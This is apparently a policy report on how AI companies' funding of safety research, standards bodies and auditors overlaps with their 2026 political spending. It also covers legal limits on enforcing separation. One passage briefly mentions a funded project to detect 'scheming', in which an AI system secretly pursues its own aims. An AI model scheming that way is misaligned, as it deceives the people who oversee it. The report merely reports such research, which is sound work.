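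Meridian asked for proposals for the second round. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year. It described the fund as "independent of its funders" and promised that critics of the funders could still win grants. Applicants had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy and be able to sign a standard grant agreement.

The promise to critics was worth making, but it is hard to check. A reviewer who disliked an applicant's views could hide this by giving the proposal a low score for feasibility. A small fund could keep records of rejected proposals, which would help, especially if they included the reviewers' scores.

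The call also shows how a fund can shape a field while leaving each researcher free. Its six suggested topics included whether a chatbot could help someone obtain a dangerous virus and whether developers could remove hazardous knowledge from a model. These are important questions, and applicants could suggest others within biosecurity. But none of the six was about how companies behave, such as whether they finish their own safety tests before releasing a model. The funders had little to fear from the list, because even if every study turned out badly for their models, the results would mostly call for better safeguards and more research.

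Meridian's publication rules were fairly good. In its call for applications, Meridian favoured open release, asked applicants to justify any limits on access, and required a plan for handling findings that could be dangerous to publish.

### The Forum takes over

In May 2025 (June, according to the Forum), the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it would close, and it hoped to finish by the end of September. It blamed a financial crisis caused by a shrinking number of projects and difficult conditions for American non-profits. Nothing in Meridian's account suggests a dispute with the AI companies. The fund lost its independent administrator because Meridian, a separate organisation with its own staff to pay, ran out of money.

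The Forum took over the fund, although another non-profit, a university or a government research funder could have done so. According to the notice on the AI Safety Fund's website, the reasons were the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to match research spending to new safety priorities. Both points may be true, and researchers who need access to a model might welcome them. But a firewall is supposed to limit the Forum's connection to developers, and the notice presents that connection as an advantage.

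An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* described the fund as "administered independently". The current version still calls the research independent but says that the Forum manages the fund directly.

A researcher might want to test whether a member company's safeguards fail more often than the company claims. Under Meridian, the company could have objected through the advisory committee or declined to give more money later. Now the Forum's staff would handle the proposal, and their executive director answers to a board that may include the company's head of policy. Even if no director said anything, the staff could wonder whether one might. The philanthropic donors contributed to a fund with an outside administrator, but an industry association now spends what is left.

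It isn't clear how much the change affected the second round. Proposals were due on 20 January 2025, Meridian announced its closure in May, and the Forum announced the winners in December. Meridian might have finished the selection before it handed over, or the Forum might have made the final choices. The Forum's announcement refers only to "a rigorous review process". The Forum could settle the matter by publishing the dates of the decisions and the names of the reviewers.

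The winning projects don't appear to have been chosen to protect the industry's image. Apollo Research is building ways to detect "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm. If the Forum chose these projects, that is some evidence in its favour, though it isn't evidence about the proposals that lost.

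SecureBio and another winner, Nemesys Insights, had done earlier work with the fund's money. They may have won because they are good at the work, and few teams have the right skills. But a team that hopes for a third grant has reason to stay on good terms with the Forum.

The earlier projects show how publication can depend on decisions outsiders cannot see. SecureBio's 322-question test of whether AI models can help with practical virus research is now available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, according to the annual report. The roughly 1,000 prompts Nemesys wrote on bacterial weapons were still awaiting an "information hazard review" when the report came out. Caution is reasonable because the prompts might help somebody build a weapon, but the report gives neither the reviewers' names nor a deadline, and an open-ended delay would also suit a company whose model had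 done badly. A panel with no company staff could make the same decision and publish its reasons in general terms.

About $9.2 million of the fund has gone to the two rounds of grants. The annual report describes the fund as a $12 million initiative, so at most $2.8 million remained before administrative costs. The Forum plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that address "urgent bottlenecks", but it hasn't published who decides what is urgent. On its current page about the fund, it also gives no rules for selecting grants and doesn't say whether Meridian's conflict-of-interest policy still applies. A few bad decisions would do only modest harm with a sum this small, but the rules would matter much more if the companies refilled the fund.

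### A government selects: the Alignment Project

In Britain's Alignment Project, a public body chooses which research to fund. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the project in July 2025 to support work on making AI systems behave as people intend. Public bodies, charities and companies jointly fund it. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the first partners, and OpenAI joined in early 2026 with a gift of £5.6 million. Renaissance Philanthropy, an American non-profit that organises research funding for donors, also supports the project.

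OpenAI said that its money did not influence the selection process and would let the project fund more of the proposals that had already passed review. If so, the order of events provides some protection. Suppose reviewers rank 100 proposals and the project can afford the best 40. A company's gift then pays for numbers 41 to 50, and the company has had no say in the ranking. This works only if the company commits the money before it sees the list, since otherwise it could decide whether to give based on whether it likes those ten proposals.

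The assurance would also be more convincing if it came from the people who select the projects than if it came from a company that pays for them. It covers only one round of grants, and in the next round the selectors will know which companies might give again.

The AI Security Institute has another reason to stay on good terms with the companies, because it tests their models and relies on them for access. A company that disliked a grant could delay sharing its next model with the testers, without threatening the Alignment Project's budget. There is no sign that any company has done this, but a rule about grant money wouldn't prevent it. Unlike the Forum's staff, though, the institute doesn't answer to a board of company representatives.

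### Credits and access: the AI Biosecurity Lab

The AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in October 2026, depends instead on gifts in kind. Companies give it access to their models and credits to pay for using them. These gifts are clearly useful for research on biological risks, since cash doesn't help a scientist who isn't allowed to run the model. They also give companies several kinds of leverage that cash doesn't.

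A laboratory can spend cash on anything, including access to a rival's model or a statistician's salary, but it can spend a company's credits only on that company's products. If one company gives $1 million in credits and another gives nothing, researchers will find it much easier to study the first company's models. The first company then unfairly gets more scrutiny, while the other escapes it by giving nothing.

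Credits may also cost the giver less than they are worth to the receiver. If a company spends $300,000 to run queries with a list price of $1 million, it can announce a $1 million gift. The researchers still get the full value, so this isn't a reason to refuse credits, but a comparison of funders' contributions should separate credits from cash.

A company can also withdraw access in the middle of a study, whereas it can't take back a grant it has already paid. The reason is sometimes innocent, such as retiring the model, but the researchers might still be unable to repeat a test that produced an alarming result. Because the queries usually run on the company's own computers, the company may also be able to see what the researchers are testing months before they publish. If its policy staff could read those records, they could prepare a response before legislators had heard of the study.

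Contracts could deal with most of this. A company could guarantee access to a fixed version of each model until the study ends, give up any right to approve the results, and keep researchers' queries away from its policy and communications staff. It would be better still for the laboratory to buy access to every company's models with cash from a common pool, so that no company could tell which studies its money had funded.

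### The planned standards authority

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have more power than any research fund, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would use it to set rules for their own industry. The detailed reports from September 2026 describe it as a plan, although some accounts treat it as if it already existed. On 15 September, The Straits Times reported that the companies were working on a standards body. On 28 September, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) still described it as a plan, with a target launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

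The idea became public on 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the US brokers' regulator, which works under a federal agency. The AI companies first considered a partnership with the government, then turned to self-regulation when those plans stalled, according to a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

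The same report describes what the authority would do:

- It would support safety tests by outsiders before companies deploy their models.
- It would write rules for reporting incidents.
- It would turn the voluntary safety and security promises that companies have made into specific standards.
- It would decide what qualifications independent auditors of models and laboratories need.

A working group was still discussing whether the authority should test models itself, which a centre in the US Commerce Department does now.

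Each of these jobs could affect legislation. A company that wanted to stop a state's incident-reporting bill could argue that the authority's rules made the bill unnecessary. That argument might be good if the rules were strict and the authority enforced them. But the companies would control both the argument and the evidence for it, unless outsiders on the board had real power. None of the reports describes a rule on lobbying by the authority, or on members' use of its name when they lobby.

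The known candidate for chief executive shows why rules about people are hard to write. 金融界 reports that the companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, though there is no report that he has accepted. He would bring knowledge of both government and industry. He was the White House's senior policy adviser on AI from January 2025 to June 2026, and before that a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the OpenAI investor that helps fund Leading the Future.

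The tobacco settlement bars officers of new trade associations from working for a member company at the same time. That rule would not prevent his appointment, because he has left the firm and the firm is an investor, not a member. A waiting period for people who had recently held political office or worked for a member's major investor would apply to him, but it would also rule out many of the people who understand the subject. A less restrictive rule would require candidates to disclose such ties and sell any shares in the companies they would oversee.

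Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has been the company's public spokesman on the plan. As with the Forum's board, OpenAI has chosen someone from its policy staff to speak for a safety project.

Nguyen and colleagues wrote about a FINRA-style body in July, when they thought the industry and the administration might soon agree on one. They argued that its success would depend on design choices people were then making. The companies have since made one of the most important choices by planning to start without a government supervisor. They can argue that talks with the government had stalled and that a voluntary body is better than none. That would be fair if the body published its rules and results so that outsiders could check.

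### Independence tests for auditors

If the authority decides who is qualified to audit AI companies, it could exclude an auditor that its members find too strict. Outsiders would need a test of independence that doesn't depend on the authority's opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside audits of AI developers, proposes such tests, including a limit on how much of an auditor's revenue may come from one client.

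A limit is needed because an auditor that gets 60 per cent of its income from one company can't afford to lose that company. If the company provides 5 per cent, the auditor can publish an unwelcome finding and survive the loss of that income.

Such a limit would be difficult to meet in a market with so few customers. An auditor that works only for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic must get at least a third of its revenue from one of them. With a limit of 20 per cent, it would need at least five clients that paid about the same. Small specialist firms would probably have to take work in other fields or merge with a large auditing company with many other customers.

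The limit also addresses only dependence on a single client. Suppose an auditor gets 15 per cent of its revenue from each of the Forum's six members. It passes a 20 per cent test for every client, yet 90 per cent of its income comes from the industry. It can risk offending any one company but perhaps not all six, and the six may well agree on whether the law should require strict audits. A second limit, on combined revenue from all the authority's members, would cover this case. Only auditors with substantial work outside the industry could meet it, so a regulator might have to phase it in.

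Companies could also be barred from choosing their own auditors. They could pay into a common pool, and an outside body could assign an auditor to each company for a fixed number of years. An auditor would then gain nothing by pleasing the company it was examining. But if the companies themselves ran the body that assigned auditors, the auditors would have a strong incentive to please that body.

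### The Forum, its fund and the planned authority compared

The table compares the rules that apply to the six channels of influence. "Not published" means that the programme's public descriptions, or for the authority the reports about the plan, contain no such rule.

| Channel | Frontier Model Forum | AI Safety Fund under Meridian | AI Safety Fund under the Forum | Planned standards authority |
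|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Members commit for at least three years; fees not published | Companies and philanthropic donors paid; Meridian ran the grants | The Forum manages what is left | Not published |
| Questions | A board of company representatives oversees the work | Meridian, with advice from a committee that included company experts | The Forum; method not published | Not published |
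| People | Four of six directors work in policy or public affairs; no limit published | Conflict-of-interest policy for applicants | Not published | Not published |
| Access to data and models | Members share warnings with each other; who may see them is not published | Grants only for research on deployed models | Not published | Not published |
| Publication | Not published | Open release preferred; applicants had to justify limits | Not published | Not published |
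| Reputation | The Forum promises not to lobby; rules on members' use of its name not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |

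## When the same companies and executives fund AI safety and AI politics

The Frontier Model Forum promises not to lobby, but the promise doesn't bind its member companies, their executives or their investors. Many of them spent heavily on politics in 2026. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies and a few leading executives and investors gave more than $180 million before the November elections to super PACs and groups that don't name their donors. The AI Safety Fund, by comparison, is a $12 million initiative.

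The comparison exaggerates the imbalance because the companies also pay for safety research by their own staff. The $180 million also includes gifts from donors who were trying to defeat each other's candidates, and it combines gifts by executives with gifts by companies, which OpenAI says are separate.

### Two networks on opposite sides

Two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, dominated the spending on AI policy. Leading the Future wants light national rules that override state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Each has one super PAC for Republican candidates, another for Democrats, and an affiliated non-profit. Sledge reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million.

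The fundraising totals in the table come from two 2026 Axios articles, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known AI industry donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million, not for elections; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
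| Money the network says it has raised | More than $140 million by April 2026 | More than $80 million by June 2026 |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates it backed who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Federal filings summarised in Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026) show that Leading the Future's own committee took in about $76 million up to 14 October and passed $47 million of it to other committees. Adding those transfers to the other committees' spending would count the same money twice. The network announced $140 million, but the difference isn't all hidden money, because some of the affiliated super PACs raise their own funds and disclose their donors.

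*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites an independent tracker's estimate that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. That is well below the two networks' combined totals, probably because those totals include more than direct spending on these races. Leading the Future's higher win rate means little, since it spent most of its general election money on safe seats.

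*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz's political giving over the whole election cycle at $116 million and the Brockmans' at $50 million. The Brockmans' total matches their $25 million for Leading the Future plus the $25 million that *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reports they gave to support President Trump in 2025. Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to Leading the Future, joined the South Carolina Senate race in the final weeks and backed the losing candidate. On election day in November, Leading the Future's latest accounts ran only to 14 October, so voters could not see who had given to it after that.

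In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the vote, and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the group plans to spend again in 2028.

AI companies also lobby directly. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, nearly 60 per cent more than in the same months of 2025, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024. Roughly half of that was spent in the first nine months of 2026, and that half is about twice what the AI Safety Fund has awarded in grants since 2023. The figures exclude lobbying of state legislatures, which have passed most of the recent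 AI laws, and all spending by Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

### The personal-capacity defence

OpenAI's fullest statement on the Brockmans' donation is *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026. In it, the company distances itself from Leading the Future and says that it has given nothing to candidates or campaigns and has no employee-funded political committee. It says staff may give money or advice as private citizens, but they don't speak for OpenAI when they do. The statement also criticises astroturfing, in which a paid campaign is presented as spontaneous.

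A month earlier Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had described the relationship differently in text messages quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. He said that four entities, including OpenAI, funded his project. He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt with Zac Moffat and Josh Vlasto, who run Leading the Future, and not with him.

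Both organisations deny this. Leading the Future said that neither it nor any affiliated group had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffat and Vlasto alone make the decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

Leamer should know who funds his own group, but he may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for the Brockmans, and he wasn't part of the conversations between the funders and Leading the Future's leaders. But OpenAI's denial could be true even if the Brockmans' money reached Build American AI through Leading the Future, which funds it. Outsiders can't check, because Build American AI doesn't publish its donors.

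Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, advised on the creation of Leading the Future. Transformer reports that people in AI policy circles believe he picked Vlasto to help lead it, which neither organisation denied when asked. OpenAI says that people setting up the group consulted him and that he has no involvement now. Even by that account, the executive in charge of OpenAI's politics helped start a group that the company says is independent of it.

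The defence that people donate in a personal capacity is convincing for ordinary employees. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, names an OpenAI researcher among the donors who helped candidates in favour of AI regulation. Few people would treat that as a gift from OpenAI, because a researcher doesn't decide how the company spends its money. Greg Brockman, the company's president, may have a say in that, so an applicant for an OpenAI grant has reason to care about his politics even if he donates his own money. An applicant for an Anthropic grant has the same reason to care about Amodei's politics.

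A firewall could depend on the donor's authority within the company. For example, a company could keep an executive who gives more than $100,000 to campaigns about AI policy out of decisions about its safety grants. The executive could still donate, and someone else could decide on the grants.

### Anthropic's restricted gifts

Anthropic gave to Public First Action in its own name, so it can't use the personal-capacity defence and relies on ring-fencing instead. Anthropic (2026) announced the first $20 million in February without mentioning a restriction on elections. In April, Transformer reported that Public First Action could not use the money to influence federal elections. When Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, it said that neither gift may be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

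Public First Action could easily have obeyed this rule. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, only $20 million of it from Anthropic. Other donors had therefore supplied over $60 million, close to what Public First says it spent on the elections. But Anthropic's payments for public education left more of the other donors' money for campaigns.

Hardly any of those other donors are known, so the public can't tell how many of them work for Anthropic or own its shares. By April, six named people had given directly to Public First's super PACs. They included Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made the largest of these gifts, $500,000, and told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the industry's political spending. The overlap between safety research and politics therefore includes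 individual researchers as well as companies.

In April, Anthropic also registered AnthroPAC, a committee that can give employees' voluntary contributions to candidates from both parties. Federal law caps each employee's contribution at $5,000 a year (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026). The sums will be small compared with the gifts to Public First Action, but the committee makes it harder to describe the company's political work as public education alone.

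### The AI Alliance and New York's RAISE Act

Some organisations do safety work and advocacy under the same name. The AI Alliance is a non-profit whose members include Meta, IBM, Intel and universities such as New York University, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon. It has catalogued "trustworthy" datasets and ranked priorities for AI safety. It has also opposed several AI safety measures, including New York's RAISE Act.

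*New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) describes the Alliance's campaign against the RAISE Act. In June 2025 the Alliance wrote to New York legislators that the bill was "unworkable". From 23 November it ran advertisements titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth" on Meta's platforms. The advertisements cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people.

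In December Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker version of the bill. The legislature's version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or injuries from a chemical or biological weapon. Hochul's version dropped this ban, gave companies more time to report safety incidents and reduced the fines.

The advertisements probably had little to do with it. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had spent between $57,000 and almost $70,000 on Facebook advertisements over the summer. Many companies also lobbied the governor directly. The Alliance's distinctive contribution was its membership, because a legislator may discount a complaint from Meta but take more notice of one from an organisation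 that includes Cornell.

Field asked the universities whether they knew about the campaign. Only Northeastern University replied, and it had not commented before the article appeared. The universities may have joined for the research and never approved the advertisements. A rule like INPO's ban on promotional work would have prevented the campaign, and a weaker rule could have required the Alliance to list the members that supported the campaign.

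Meta also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, a safety organisation that promises not to lobby. Meta can therefore fund the Forum while another organisation it backs campaigns against a safety bill. The Forum could keep its promise without limiting Meta's ability to lobby.

### The argument that overlap defeats a firewall

Companies can argue that none of this has touched the research they fund, and nobody has shown that it has. But a critic can reply that influence doesn't require interference. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

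1. The funder decides whether to renew the money.
2. The funder has a political stake in what the research finds.
3. The researchers, and the people who run the grants, know both of these things.
4. They therefore steer away from unwelcome findings without anyone telling them to.

If this is right, a firewall that forbids funders from interfering would achieve very little. An auditor could read every email between a company and its grantees and find nothing wrong.

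How much control the funder has over renewal depends on the contract. A multi-year grant delays the decision, and an endowment removes it, because the researchers already have the money. Fixed payments gave similar protection to the foundation created by the 1998 tobacco settlement. A pledge protects the recipient much less. According to Curi, the Brockmans withdrew their second gift to Leading the Future partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff, even though OpenAI says it has no part in running the group.

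Endowments are expensive, though. At a spending rate of 5 per cent a year, a research group that needs $1.2 million annually would need a $24 million endowment, twice the size of the AI Safety Fund. An endowed group that wants to expand must also go back to donors.

Good evidence supports the premise about a political stake. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act. People who care this much about one legislator would presumably care about a study of whether his law works. But plenty of safety research has no obvious political side. A better method for detecting deception in AI models could help a company argue that it can police itself, or help a legislator argue that inspections are practical.

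A funder's politics can also change before a research project is finished. OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have protected AI companies from liability. After employees objected, the company dropped its support and endorsed a much stricter bill. Transformer reports that the change took weeks. A researcher who had toned down a paper on liability to please OpenAI could have published it after the company stopped wanting the milder version.

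Having funders with opposed politics helps protect research from bias on some questions. If OpenAI's president and Anthropic support rival political networks, a research fund that depends on both companies has a funder to object when results seem slanted in either direction. The Health Effects Institute relied on a similar balance between carmakers and their regulator. The AI companies' disagreement could protect researchers quite well when they study whether federal law should override state laws. It would protect them less when they study whether companies should delay their next models by a year, because all the companies would lose sales.

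Funders who disagree with each other may also encourage vagueness. Transformer describes Build American AI as caught between Andreessen Horowitz, which has long argued against state AI laws, and OpenAI, which has come to support some of them. The group published friendlier messages about those laws while its network kept spending to support candidates who opposed strict regulation. Unlike an advocacy group, a research group isn't supposed to please its donors, but researchers whose funders disagree might also be tempted to write conclusions that offend nobody.

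Grantees can learn about their funders' political donations because Anthropic announces its own and newspapers report the Brockmans'. Each filing that helps voters see who is paying for an advertisement also helps grantees see what their funders want. Secrecy would be worse, since the public would know less and grantees would still hear rumours. A common pool can at least hide which company's money paid for which study, though everyone would still know which companies had contributed.

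The hardest step to prove is that people who know what a funder wants adjust their positions to suit it. Even the lopsided reviews of passive smoking don't prove this, because the industry may have picked authors who already agreed with it. Leading the Future's network may have adjusted in this way. Build American AI endorsed the stricter Illinois bill shortly after OpenAI did, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act despite having spent millions against Bores. Even if OpenAI gives the two groups no directions, as it says, they may have followed its lead. But the Illinois bill had already passed, and both groups could have been responding to public opinion.

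OpenAI's employees are evidence that financial dependence does not always prevent dissent. They depend on the company for their whole salary, which is more than most grantees get from any one funder. Yet they pressed Lehane about Leading the Future at a tense meeting in May, and some gave money to candidates whom the network opposed or might have opposed. However, skilled AI researchers can easily find another job, while a small non-profit that studies AI safety has few other sources of money.

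Researchers also have a reputational reason to resist pressure from funders, because being caught hiding an unwelcome result may hurt a scientist for much longer than a grant would have lasted. But colleagues can only judge the work they see, and they never see a proposal that a researcher decided not to write. The argument that overlapping funding biases research is therefore most convincing about the choice of questions. A firewall can address part of that problem by having outsiders commission studies that no applicant has dared to propose.

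### What an unwelcome finding costs

The pressure researchers feel also depends on what they could lose, and an invented example shows how much the rules can change this. Suppose a research group has a budget of $2 million a year. Four AI companies provide 60 per cent of it, or $300,000 each, and the rest comes from sources with no stake in AI. The group finds that a safeguard all four companies use often fails. Each company independently has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to end its support as a result.

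If any one company can block renewal of the whole joint grant, the group keeps its money only if no company objects. The chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. The group therefore has a 59 per cent chance of losing $1.2 million, an expected loss of about $708,000.

If each company can withdraw only its own share, the expected loss is four times 20 per cent of $300,000, or $240,000. If the companies have committed the money for five years and the finding appears at the end of the first, the group cannot lose any of it for the next four years.

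| Rule on renewal | Expected loss in the next year | Share of the group's budget | Chance of losing all $1.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one company can block the joint grant | $708,000 | 35% | 59% |
| Each company can withdraw only its own share | $240,000 | 12% | 0.16% |
| Five-year commitment, four years left | $0 | 0% | 0% |

The 20 per cent figure is a guess, but if the companies decide independently, a joint veto is worse than separate decisions at any probability between 0 and 100 per cent. When the chance of an objection is small, the veto makes the expected loss almost four times as large.

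Companies that share a political interest might not decide independently. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that all four object, and otherwise none does. The expected loss is then $240,000 with or without a veto. But the group now has a 20 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of its budget, even if each company controls only its own share. Many organisations could survive a 12 per cent cut but not a 60 per cent one, so their managers would worry much more about this case than the expected loss suggests.

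Now suppose that two of the companies want strict laws and two want lenient ones. The finding supports strict laws, so only the two that want lenient laws might object, each with a 40 per cent chance. If each company decides separately, the expected loss is still $240,000, but the group can't lose more than $600,000. If any company can veto the grant, the chance of a block rises to 64 per cent and the expected loss to $768,000. Recruiting funders who disagree therefore protects researchers only if no single funder can block the grant.

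The five-year commitment also protects the group less as time passes. In the final year, the group will ask for another five years of support, worth $6 million. If each company has a 20 per cent chance of leaving over a finding published that year, the expected loss over the new term is $1.2 million. The researchers would be safe for most of the period but have a strong reason to avoid trouble just before renewal. The companies could fix this by starting their commitments in different years, so that no more than one share came up for renewal at a time. The AI Safety Fund's short grants offer much less security than a five-year commitment.

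### Whether pro-safety advocacy raises the same problem

In the example, the funders feared a finding that would support stricter laws, but Anthropic says it wants stricter laws. Some people conclude that its political money is harmless to safety research, while others think its support for regulation is self-serving. Pigman reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this view, Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI so that governments will adopt rules its competitors can't afford to follow.

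Anthropic replied to this kind of charge when it announced its first gift to Public First Action. It said effective regulation would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. By July it was also asking for civil penalties, independent evaluation, and a way for governments to slow or block the release of seriously dangerous models.

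The reply answers the simplest version of the charge, because a small company with a modest model would be exempt. But the rules would apply to that company as soon as it built a model powerful enough to compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic also supports tighter export controls on advanced chips and action against distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Both policies may be justified on security grounds, but they would also hold back competitors. On the other hand, a government with the power to block releases could cost Anthropic a lot of money, so self-interest alone doesn't easily explain why the company would ask for one. Sacks had a political stake too, as a member of an administration that favoured light regulation.

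A research programme doesn't need to settle Anthropic's motives, because a company that sincerely believes in strict laws still has a stake in the evidence for them. If a grantee found that chatbots give a would-be bioweapon maker little help beyond what a library offers, the result might be as inconvenient for Anthropic's policy staff as evidence that companies' own safety tests miss serious dangers would be for Leading the Future. The grantee would have the same reason to worry about grant renewal in either case.

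A pro-safety company's pressure on researchers is harder to predict than a cigarette maker's. A study showing that Anthropic's own model is dangerous could help the company's lobbyists but hurt its sales. It is hard to please a funder whose departments want different results, which may give researchers some freedom. But outsiders who look for bias in only one direction could miss it.

A defender of pro-safety funding could say that underestimating a danger is worse than exaggerating it, since exaggeration wastes money and underestimation may lead to deaths. This is a good reason for legislators to be cautious when the evidence is uncertain, but not for researchers to lean towards alarm, because a legislator who then adds a margin of safety would be counting the same caution twice. False alarms can also draw money and attention away from a more serious danger.

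The same scrutiny should apply to philanthropic funders. Curi describes Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that has supported AI safety groups for years, as having close ties to many top AI executives, especially at Anthropic. If a research fund received money from both the philanthropy and those executives, its funders might share the same political outlook. Before counting them as a check on each other, the fund could ask every funder which AI bills they had supported or opposed in the past two years, then limit the share of its budget that could come from funders on the same side.

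## Why regulators may be unable to enforce separation

A research fund can voluntarily adopt a limit on like-minded funders. If it doesn't, or if a company breaks a promise to keep its lobbyists away from its grantees, someone with legal power would have to step in. In the United States, the Constitution would be the hardest of several obstacles for a regulator to overcome, but it mainly protects the companies' own lobbying and leaves the government more room to regulate the research programme.

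### Lobbying with public money and with a company's own

The First Amendment protects free speech and the right to petition the government, and courts apply it to companies as well as people. Congress therefore can't simply forbid a company to lobby, but it can refuse to pay for the lobbying.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983). A group that campaigned on tax policy applied for charitable status so that donors could deduct gifts that would pay for its lobbying. The tax agency refused, and the Court unanimously upheld the refusal. It reasoned that a tax exemption works much like a cash grant, and that Congress had merely declined to subsidise the group's lobbying. The group could still lobby through a separate social welfare organisation, whose donors get no deduction. The two only had to incorporate separately and keep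 records showing that deductible gifts didn't pay for lobbying.

In an example that fits AI safety research well, the justices added that Congress could fund an organisation that fights teenage drug abuse and forbid it to lobby state legislatures with the money.

A year later, in *FCC v. League of Women Voters of California*, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a condition on federal grants that barred public broadcasters from airing editorials. The majority objected that a station that got only 1 per cent of its income from those grants could not editorialise even with private money. It said a law that let stations editorialise through affiliates, using non-federal funds, would have been valid.

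The distinction is clearest in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had required groups that received grants to fight HIV/AIDS abroad not to use the money to promote prostitution, and to adopt a policy opposing it. Nobody challenged the first condition, but some groups challenged the second because they wanted to stay neutral, partly to avoid making it harder to work with prostitutes on prevention. The Court struck down the second condition by six votes to two, since an organisation can't profess a belief when it spends federal money and then drop it "on its own time and dime". The Congressional Research Service's *Restrictions on the Speech of Recipients of Federal Funds* (2013) explains that the government has wide latitude over the message inside a federal programme but may not control speech outside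 it.

Within a programme it funds, the government can require substantial separation. The 2013 opinion discusses *Rust v. Sullivan*, a 1991 case in which the Court upheld rules that kept federally funded family planning projects "physically and financially separate" from abortion advocacy. The HIV/AIDS programme also had guidelines for judging whether a grantee was independent of an affiliate, based on whether the two had separate legal status, staff, accounts, premises and signs. The Court struck down the compulsory pledge despite these guidelines, but a safety programme could use the same five tests to judge its independence from a lobbying group.

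The table applies these cases to rules that Congress might consider, along with *Citizens United*, which concerns companies' own money.

| Possible rule | Likely result | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| A safety institute may not lobby with its federal grant | Lawful | *Regan* |
| The funded project must have separate accounts and premises from the institute's advocacy | Lawful if the institute can still advocate elsewhere | *Rust* |
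| An institute that takes any federal money may not advocate at all | Unlawful | *League of Women Voters* |
| Grantees must declare support for an AI safety law | Unlawful | *Alliance for Open Society* |
| A company that funds safety research may not buy election advertisements | Unlawful | *Citizens United* |

The table makes the boundaries look clearer than they are. Chief Justice Roberts acknowledged in 2013 that the line between a programme and what lies outside it is "hardly clear", because a legislature can define the programme broadly enough to include the disputed condition. For instance, Congress could create a programme for "research free of political funders" and refuse money to any institute whose donors lobby. A court would have to decide whether that condition describes the research or punishes the donors.

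In the same case, the government argued that money is fungible, so federal grants for AIDS work would free a group's private money to promote prostitution. The Supreme Court replied that this assumed the grants would replace private money instead of paying for extra work, and that the government had offered no evidence that they would. Justice Scalia, in dissent, called this reply "quite naive" and thought an obvious risk was enough.

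Suppose an institute spends $4 million of private money on research and $1 million on advocacy, then receives a $2 million federal research grant. If its research spending rises to $6 million, the grant has freed no private money for advocacy. If research spending stays at $4 million and advocacy spending rises to $3 million, the grant has freed $2 million of private money for advocacy, even though the grant itself was spent on research. An official could tell the two cases apart by comparing budgets from before and after the grant. But even good evidence of such a shift might not justify a ban on the institute's privately funded advocacy, since the majority noted that the broadcasters would have lost their case if the fungibility argument were right.

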